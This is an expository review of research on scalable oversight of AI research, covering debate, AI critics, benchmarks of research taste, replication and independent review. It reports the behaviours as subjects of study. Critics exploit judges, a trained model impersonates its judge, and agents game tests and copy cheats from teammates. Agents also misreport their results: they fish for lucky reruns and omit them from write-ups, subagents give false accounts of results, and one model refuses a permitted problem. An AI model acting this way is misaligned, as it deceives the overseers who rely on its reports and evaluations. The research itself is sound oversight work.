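*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The judges had to choose between two answers without reading the stories. Two AIs that could read them each argued for a different answer over three rounds, and a tool marked the quotations that came from the text. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it.

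Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Judges became more accurate as debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants were. This is good evidence that an opponent can help a judge who lacks information. But these judges could rely on verified quotations, and no equivalent quotation can show that an experiment on one model applies to another.

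*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. The benefit was less consistent when the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no information that the judge lacked. That setup is closer to the position of someone who has all of an agent's data and code but cannot assess them.

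A judge may also need a minimum level of ability for debate to help. In experiments on code, logic and mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only above some threshold of judge ability. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work comparing debate with three other oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the stronger AI improved.

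### Training AIs to debate

Most of these experiments used debate to help a judge decide, whereas the original proposal was to train AIs by rewarding them for winning debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters this way raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants did not raise it. The researchers told the debaters which answers to defend, so the experiment could not show whether training would lead an AI to choose better answers.

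Pfau and colleagues tested this in 2026, aiming to eventually train better automated alignment researchers. In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model propose solutions to competition mathematics problems while another copy criticized them. A weaker, 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution. Reinforcement learning rewarded the proposer if the judge accepted the solution and the critic if the judge rejected it. The proposer's solutions became more accurate. They ended up better than those of a model trained to convince the judge without a critic, but worse than those of a model trained on the correct answers.

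But the critic learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. It condemned every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first agreed that a solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The gain in accuracy is tentative, because the results shown came from one training run of each kind and the researchers had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison.

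Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with more capable models and harder problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters.) Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

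Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, which is 4.7 points above the peak without a critic, so debate closed 45% of that gap (2.1 points). The stability matters more than the extra two points because, on a task with no known answers, a laboratory could not tell when accuracy had peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

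The critic still tried to hack the judge, and in early trials without a word limit it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited its criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. This kept training stable, but a subtle flaw in a research paper might take more than 150 words to explain. In some experiments, they also told the model to give wrong answers, but training overcame the instruction. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to be deceptive might be harder to correct.

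Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, say that the critic's honesty is not the main concern because the laboratory would discard the critic after training and keep the model that proposes solutions. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. This makes sense if the aim is to train a better researcher, but it is less reassuring for a laboratory that wants to know whether a particular paper is right, because a critic that condemns everything does not tell good papers from bad. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposals improved even as the judge's verdicts got worse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debaters that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

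### Whether the critic has to learn

The theory relies on both debaters trying their hardest to win, but some experiments suggest that a critic can help without training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, published in 2026, imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each of 28 questions on coding, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. Each question required more than 50,000 responses and cost about $500.

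On the coding questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the strongest criticisms instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. Pfau, who worked on the study, later found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary criticisms helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging one usually added very little.

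In Google DeepMind's early trials, by contrast, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that Arcadia Alignment only selected among existing solutions, whereas a model in training can learn new ways to fool a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot show whether a model that learns a trick on one question would use it on others.

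Early results for prover-estimator debate are less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on long reasoning tasks with known answers. They matched the rewards to the theory, but found that its assumptions systematically failed to hold for real models. The theory assumes, for example, that each debater comes close to its best possible play.

### Tests on real research

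None of these experiments used real research outputs. The judges considered stories, puzzles, mathematics, logic, images and code, and the social science project in Li and colleagues' paper was only an illustration. Wells and colleagues note that their mathematics problems are much more clear-cut than the tasks they ultimately care about. Google DeepMind plans to try fuzzy tasks, perhaps using a more powerful AI judge's verdicts in place of known correct answers, though that judge could make the same mistakes as the debaters.

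Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that people finished after a model's training cutoff, so that the experimenters would know the results but the model would not. The experimenters could give non-experts a project's early documents and see whether debate helped them reach the conclusions that later work supported. This would test judgements of relevance as well as facts, but only on questions that researchers have already settled.

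## Can AI critics tell good research from bad?

An AI critic can help a person review research by looking for specific flaws, such as the missing runs in the cheating experiment, or by judging whether a project is worth doing. By 2024, AI critics were finding more bugs in short programs than paid human reviewers did. Judging whether a project is worth doing is harder. In August 2026, researchers tested whether 19 leading models could predict which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer, and the results of all but one were indistinguishable from guessing.

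### Training a critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI's Superalignment team trained to criticize computer code. The team used RLHF, which needs people to say which critiques are good. But people who can't find a bug themselves may not know whether a critique has found it. The team therefore paid programmers to insert the bugs:

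1. A programmer adds a subtle bug to a program written by ChatGPT and records what is wrong with it. The programmer also checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. AI critics write several critiques of the altered program.
3. The programmer, who knows where the bug is, rates each critique on whether it caught the bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it complained about trivial or imaginary ones, and how helpful it was overall.
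4. The team trains the critic on the overall ratings with RLHF.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred AI critiques to the reviewers' critiques more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% on ChatGPT's own errors. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT's bug detection, but wrote that some people could surely outperform CriticGPT.

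When the team trained critics only on programs without inserted bugs, raters agreed less about which critiques were better, and the critics did much worse. A laboratory could insert flaws into research too, for example by deleting the timed-out runs from a sound experiment, and reward critics that noticed. This would train critics to find the flaws that people know how to plant. McAleese and colleagues warn that even in code, the inserted bugs were quite different from the errors models make naturally.

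### False alarms

Suppose a critic reviews 100 studies, 10 of which have a serious flaw. It catches 9 of the 10, but it also objects to 27 of the 90 sound studies. Its recall, the share of real flaws it finds, is 90%, but its precision, the share of its objections that are correct, is only 25% (9 of 36). A reviewer who investigates every objection will spend most of that time on sound studies and may start to ignore the critic. A critic that objected to every study would have perfect recall but be useless, and the critics that learned to condemn everything in debate training came close to this.

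When CriticGPT listed more problems in a program, it was more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include an imaginary one. To control this tradeoff, OpenAI generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest score from the reward model, plus a bonus for each passage it criticized. A larger bonus produced longer critiques. OpenAI did not know which balance between finding real bugs and avoiding imaginary ones would be best for training.

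Human reviewers working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms. They started from its comments, often deleting some and occasionally adding their own. However, they could run the code to check a comment, and there is no comparable test for a critic's claim that an experiment is too artificial.

OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. But it shows that a critic trained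 mainly on code can expose errors that human raters have approved, even in other subjects.

The programs in these tests were short, and the team did not study bugs spread across many lines. Flaws in research are often spread out. For example, a reader would have to compare the log with the results to notice missing runs, since each looks fine alone.

By 2026 researchers were using AI critics on whole experiments, as Anthropic did when it had monitors review its agents' code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave an auditor based on Claude Opus 5.5 all the instructions, transcripts and logs of each AI research run and had it look for scores obtained by breaking the rules. The most common violation was training on data meant only for checking the agents' progress. People confirmed every accusation before discarding a result, which dealt with false alarms but could not reveal violations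 the auditor had missed. The auditor cleared all the final submissions from four of the strongest models, including Opus 5.5 itself, whose blind spots it may share.

### Judging safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can judge a research project's value. This kind of test has no inserted bug to serve as the right answer, so the benchmark uses the preferences of experienced safety researchers. A model reads two research proposals and is correct if it prefers the one that a researcher preferred.

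Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It started from 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic and inferred what questions might have prompted them. The final set had 45 questions, some written by the experimenters, and Opus wrote three new proposals for each. One question was how to anticipate a scheming model's attacks when nobody had designed a test for them. Opus proposed measuring whether a model could attack its monitoring system more successfully if it could observe details such as response delays.

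Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them rated each proposal alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Two people who have just talked will agree more, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. The table shows how often they matched. Guessing would produce a match about 50% of the time.

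| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not make researchers agree more overall. Only confident judgements made after a discussion predicted other researchers' preferences clearly better than chance. The rise from 59% to 68% may be partly luck, because it is based on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

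Recordings of the discussions suggest why agreement was so low. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Conversation can fix both problems. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize or how future AIs would behave, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Researchers can disagree for these reasons even when they understand a proposal perfectly.

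To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, 74 of which compared proposals written for different questions.

They estimated that another expert would agree with 77% of these choices. To get this figure, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the other discussion pair and checked which was higher, because often no single researcher in that pair had scored both. For the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe unusually clear choices. Across all the proposals, one experienced researcher's preference barely predicted another's, which is a serious problem for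 any plan that relies on a few experts to decide which AI-written projects deserve funding or computing power.

### How much a score of 60% means

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, or about 55 of the 92 pairs. A model that guessed on every pair would get 46 right on average, and 95% of the time it would get between about 37 and 55 (roughly 40% to 60%). Fable 5's score is at the top of that range. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one did that well. The true margin of error is probably wider than ten points, because the 92 pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. A model that misjudges a proposal appearing in ten pairs may get most of those ten wrong.

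Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. But no other model improved in both tests, and the two tests used the same pairs. The evidence that Fable 5 did worse than the researchers is stronger, since chance would not usually produce a 17-point gap.

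Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%. A score below chance (50%) may be bad luck, but it can also mean that a model consistently prefers something the researchers do not care about.

Fable 5 seems to have had a preference of this kind. It was right on 69% of the pairs that compared proposals for different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that compared proposals for the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's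 stated probability by up to 25 points.

These biases may be easy to correct now that someone has found them. Until they are corrected, a laboratory that used such a model to choose among thousands of proposals would keep favouring the ones that answered the question most literally.

### Time and correctness

The researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them. One reader objected that this was not enough for a considered opinion, and that the models had not been given a fair chance either, because they used few tokens and could not search the web. The models also had nobody to discuss the proposals with, so the results show that they did worse than researchers who had talked to a colleague, but not that they have worse taste than researchers in general. More time might help both the researchers and the models.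 Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, which suggests that more time would help at least one model.

The proposals may also have been unusually hard for AI to tell apart. Before the researchers saw them, Opus 4.6 had filtered them over several rounds, each time writing many candidates and keeping those it rated best. If this removed most of the weaknesses an AI can recognize, the remaining differences would be ones that people notice more easily. A laboratory whose agents filter their own ideas before presenting them would face the same difficulty, so the filtering also makes the test more realistic.

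A deeper objection is that TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so nobody knows which would have produced the best research. If most safety researchers overrate a fashionable technique, a model that also overrates it will score higher than one that judges it correctly. TASTE can therefore show whether a model's judgement is as good as researchers', but not whether it is better. This matters most for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where by definition experts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

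Other benchmarks compare models' judgements with what the research community did later. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then measured how closely these matched what researchers published in 2026. The proposals took similar broad directions, but their concrete approaches matched far less closely. *TastyBench* (2025) found that models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would be cited, but questioned whether citations were a good measure of taste. Publications and citations are easier to count than expert opinions, but they still reflect researchers' interest in the work rather than its merit.

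### Choosing experiments with a score

Jaffe and Sherburn tested a kind of judgement with measurable results. They gave a model a machine learning problem and had it choose each experiment in turn and interpret the results. The eight problems included selecting training data, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code so that the tested model's programming skill wouldn't affect the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

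The experimenters also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits but could not use AI to plan experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and only the best attempt counted. This made the comparison harder for the models, whose results were averaged over six attempts.

The main measure was the compute multiplier, which compares how much chip time a person and a model need to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused to attempt one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone barely changed the result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

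Neither the models nor the experts needed very original ideas. Claude Fable 5 classified 540 of the models' final submissions, as well as the experts' submissions, and found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined published techniques. Researchers can do well on such problems by quickly recognizing which known ideas are worth trying, which is a large part of everyday research but not all of it.

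### Why the results differ

Claude Opus 5 took both tests, so the difference can't be explained by TasteVal having tested newer models. On four of the TasteVal problems its multiplier was 1.12, about level with the best experts, while on TASTE it was close to chance. A model can therefore be very good at choosing experiments and still fail to predict which projects safety researchers prefer.

The two tests differ in too many ways to show exactly why their results differ. In TasteVal, the model worked on a problem someone else had chosen, received a score after each experiment, and could change course. In TASTE, it had to compare whole projects after reading them once, and it never learned how any of them turned out. TasteVal's scores were also objective, while experts disagreed with about a quarter of the answers in TASTE. Neither test compared alignment research with other research, so the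 contrast is not evidence that models are worse at alignment research.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a cleaner comparison by removing the score from four of their problems. They told the models only that a hidden score existed, so the models had to devise their own ways of measuring progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had kept their scores and might also have done worse without them. Still, a fall of about half for both models suggests that much of their skill depends on having a score to optimize. Opus 4.5 usually tested its ideas on part of its own training data, which often misled it about how well they worked.

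*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) shows a similar pattern in political science. It compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading researcher and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Models also made mistakes that a score does not prevent. The best human experts in TasteVal began by running the same experiment several times to see how much the result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it could easily mistake a lucky run for progress. A critic that reads the finished report may not catch this, because a lucky result and a real one can look the same.

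## What do replication and independent review add?

A reviewer may have to repeat an experiment to tell a real result from a lucky one. How much the reviewer learns depends on what changes in the repeat and on whether the reviewer is likely to make the same mistakes as the researcher.

### Four ways to check an experiment

Suppose the agent's code in the cheating experiment described earlier drops the runs that hit the time limit before calculating the 5% cheating rate. A reviewer who reruns the code will get 5% again. The rerun would still show whether the number came from the code and whether the agent released everything needed to produce it.

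The reviewer could also repeat the experiment with new random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the training examples. This would show how much the 5% varies by chance, but the code would drop the timed-out runs every time.

Rebuilding the experiment from its written description might expose the problem. If the agent described its measure only as the share of runs with cheating, the reviewer would count every run and get about 19%, and somebody would have to find out why the numbers differ. But if the agent described the exclusion as part of the method, a reviewer who followed the description would repeat the exclusion.

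Finally, the reviewer could test the conclusion in a new setting, such as another model with different coding tasks. If the method failed there, it might still work on the original model and tasks.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Invented or miscopied numbers; missing files | Bugs; lucky seeds; a bad measure |
| New random seeds | Results due to chance | Bugs; rules that drop inconvenient data; a bad measure |
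| Rebuilding from the description | Bugs; steps missing from the description | Flaws in the design; a bad measure |
| A new setting | Conclusions that hold only for one model or dataset | A bad measure, if the new test also uses it; failures in settings that are unsafe to test |

A bad measure can pass all four checks. Suppose the experiment counts a run as cheating only if the model edits the test files, and training has taught the model to cheat in other ways. The measured cheating rate would then fall for every seed and every model, no matter who wrote the code.

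### The best of 20 runs

New seeds matter most when an agent has had many attempts. Suppose the scores from repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of one point. If an agent tries 20 equally good versions of the method and reports the best score, that score will average about 1.9 points above the method's true mean. The excess is about 1.2 points for the best of 5 runs and 2.5 for the best of 100.

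The reviewer can remove this gain by rerunning the winning version with new seeds. The new runs weren't used to choose the winner, so their scores are as likely to be too low as too high. The average of five new runs would typically be within about half a point of the true level (1/√5 ≈ 0.45). The reviewer should leave out the original score, because averaging it with a single new run would keep half of the gain.

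Some of the 20 versions will usually be better than others. If the real differences between them are as large as the effect of chance, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. Fresh runs would then lower the winner's score, but that version would probably still be better than most of the others.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) reported that agents had exploited chance in this way. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the published technique's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

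Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs hoping for a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both agents also wrote detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

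Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which they think undercuts the value of using AI for research. The write-ups contained few outright falsehoods, so a reviewer who read only them would have found little to object to. Rerunning the experiments would have exposed the inflated scores, but not the exaggerated novelty.

### How well AI agents replicate research

Agents could do much of this checking, and they are already very good at rerunning code. In the hardest version of the CORE-Bench benchmark, an agent receives a paper's code and data, has to get the code working, and answers questions about the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and the next four solved 97%. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with one set of tools and 51%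 with another.

These scores are probably higher than agents would achieve on typical research. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) notes that CORE-Bench favours projects that were already reproducible, and that in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code.

Rebuilding an experiment is hard for AI agents. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code. With the papers' authors, they divided the work into 8,316 items that a judge could pass or fail. They also reran each agent's code on a fresh machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent had written into its files. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine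 learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, it set in advance one result to reproduce, how close the agent had to get, and how much computing time the agent could use. Success depended heavily on what the original researchers had released.

| What the authors released | Share of papers the best agent reproduced |
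|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, so the strongest current models would probably do better. They also cite a human effort from 2019 that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code, though those were different papers.

The agents judged their own success poorly. They claimed 128 reproductions, while an AI auditor that examined their logs and outputs found 73. One model overcounted, claiming 43 when it had achieved 10, and another undercounted, claiming 19 when it had achieved 27. The agents' most common error was rebuilding a method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. Most failed attempts also stopped early, after using an average of 29% of their allotted computing time.

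A failed replication by such an agent is therefore weak evidence against a study. Suppose 90% of studies are sound, and an agent reproduces 15% of the sound ones and 1% of the unsound ones. A failure then lowers the chance that a study is sound only from 90% to 89%, while a success raises it to 99%. Replication by agents is more useful for confirming results than for rejecting them, at least until agents fail less often.

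A much larger trial produced similar confusion. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (August 2026) describes a 19-day challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from another leading machine learning conference. An automated judge counted 266 papers as fully reproduced. The challenge also uncovered real mistakes, including a flawed theorem and a paper whose code trained towards a different goal from the one in its theory. But independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and some supposed refutations were wrong.

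Many other results were inconclusive, often because the necessary materials had not been released or the tests were too small. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organizer, Hugging Face, offered early participants only $20 each in computing credit. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, one participant, JIghomena, gave a small Claude model five mathematics problems to examine a paper about detecting deception in models trained on code. The answers could not have tested the paper's main claim.

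### Reproducible results that do not answer the question

An agent can make all of its results reproducible and still do bad research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished human-written papers. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own AI use and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

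The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, fixing problems with rented computers, and supplying code to reproduce their results. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, confusing writing, and unsupported conclusions. The agent working on tables had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Repeating the experiments with new seeds might have confirmed that the tested signals failed, but it would not have supported the claim that all such signals would fail.

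The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But both agents gave up on their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent.

AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the authors later criticized, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it also never saw one it should have accepted, so its rejections don't show that it had good judgement.

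The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the problems are less likely to be specific to one model. The failures help explain why replication cannot replace expert review. The agents erred mainly in deciding what to test and what the results meant, and someone who faithfully repeated the experiments would have repeated those decisions.

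### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer is independent to the extent that whatever misled the researcher would not also mislead the reviewer. Using a different model helps because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. In one study that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, the share of AI-written papers rated comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model did the rating. Models clearly differ in what they detect or how they weigh it, but this also means that a laboratory could choose a reviewer that rates its work highly.

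A different model may still reach the same wrong conclusion if it uses the same materials. If every lie in the probe study came from a prompt containing the word "lie", any reviewer who tested the probe on those prompts would confirm that it worked, even if it detected only that word. The reviewer therefore needs new data. New code similarly protects against bugs in the original program.

A reviewer may have something to gain from approving the work. An employee may want the company to release its model on time, and an agent may earn a reward for agreeing with other reviewers. Researchers also get little credit for finding other people's mistakes. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that acclaim for flawed papers encourages less rigorous work. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* invites replications to an official track, whether or not they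 confirm the original results.

A reviewer with access to the raw logs can see runs and reasoning that a write-up leaves out, such as the missing runs in the cheating experiment or Fable 5's remark about fishing. Even a reviewer running on the same model can then catch some errors. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents delegated work to subagents, which gave false accounts of their results five times. The lead agent was told to double-check their work, and it caught all five before they reached the final papers.

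Outside reviewers can find it hard to get full access without giving up some independence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning, and METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic tools. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. They allowed this unflattering finding to appear, but readers cannot tell whether METR had to leave anything out.

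### Why many copies are not many reviewers

If a hundred copies of an agent review a study and agree, their agreement may be weaker evidence than a laboratory assumes, because the copies share blind spots and might influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how easily agents pick up cheating from their teammates. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They could report the test or submit correct code that failed it, but they were told not to write code that exploited it.

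When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat. An AI reviewer correctly rejected all but one of 172 cheats but did not stop cheating from spreading, as 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

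These agents were writing code, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often reviewers would mislead one another. They do suggest that reviewers should reach their verdicts before reading anyone else's. Otherwise, one copy might accept the missing runs in the cheating experiment, the others might follow, and the laboratory would count a hundred approvals that came from a single mistake. A laboratory also cannot assume that a reviewer that behaved well when tested alone will also behave well in a group.

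Starting with a fresh agent may help. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one accepted. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Honest warnings also reduced cheating in one experiment with a single cheater, where 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But in another experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

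Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is a reason to include different models, though no model is a safe choice in every setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

### Choosing which results to replicate

A reproduction attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12, or $66 per success. Checking whether a replication has succeeded can cost more than the attempt. Writing PaperBench's grading criteria took several weeks per paper, and grading one attempt took a human expert tens of hours. An AI judge did the grading for about $66, with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. Agents can also save human reviewers time. In a small randomized trial by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproduced papers about twice as fast with an agent's help.

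Even so, a laboratory with thousands of studies could not replicate all of them thoroughly. It should start with results that an important decision depends on, such as the claim that a training method stops cheating, if the laboratory plans to use that method on its next model. It should also rerun the winners of long searches, since their scores are probably inflated. To save money, it could do what Salunkhe and colleagues did and repeat the cheapest version of an experiment that supports the claim, but this would not show whether the claim holds at a larger scale.

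Random spot checks can measure the general quality of the research, but they offer little protection if a decision depends on a single study. Suppose 50 of a laboratory's 1,000 studies contain an error that replication would reveal, and the laboratory replicates 50 studies at random. It has about a 93% chance of picking at least one faulty study. If it finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that fewer than about 6% of all the studies have one. But any particular faulty study has only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

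### Preregistration and planted errors

Preregistration means writing down a plan before seeing the results, including how many runs to make and which to count. Anthropic's frozen method papers served a similar purpose. A reviewer also needs the logs, because an agent could have run the experiment first and registered the plan afterwards.

A plan also needs enforcing. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five hours. Software could prevent an agent from moving on early or from excluding runs it had promised to count. Salunkhe and colleagues enforced their targets by fixing them before the agents began and having the auditor check the results against them. They did not test agents without fixed targets, so we can't tell from their study how much this helped.

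A laboratory can plant errors to measure how much a reviewer misses. Suppose it hides 20 errors in a set of studies, and the reviewer finds 16 of them along with 8 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches 80% of both, so there were about 10 genuine errors and about 2 remain. If genuine errors are harder to find, more remain. The faulty tests in Vaid's experiments worked in much the same way, by separating agents that reported a problem from agents that exploited it.

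Some benchmarks contain such errors by accident. Nadgir and colleagues read agents' logs from the hardest version of CORE-Bench, which had 45 tasks, and found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts to the answer. Many had been hard to notice because earlier agents were not capable enough to run into them. A laboratory should therefore re-examine its tests whenever it gives them to a more capable agent, even if reviewers have already approved them.

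## Will skill on checkable research carry over to research that is hard to check?

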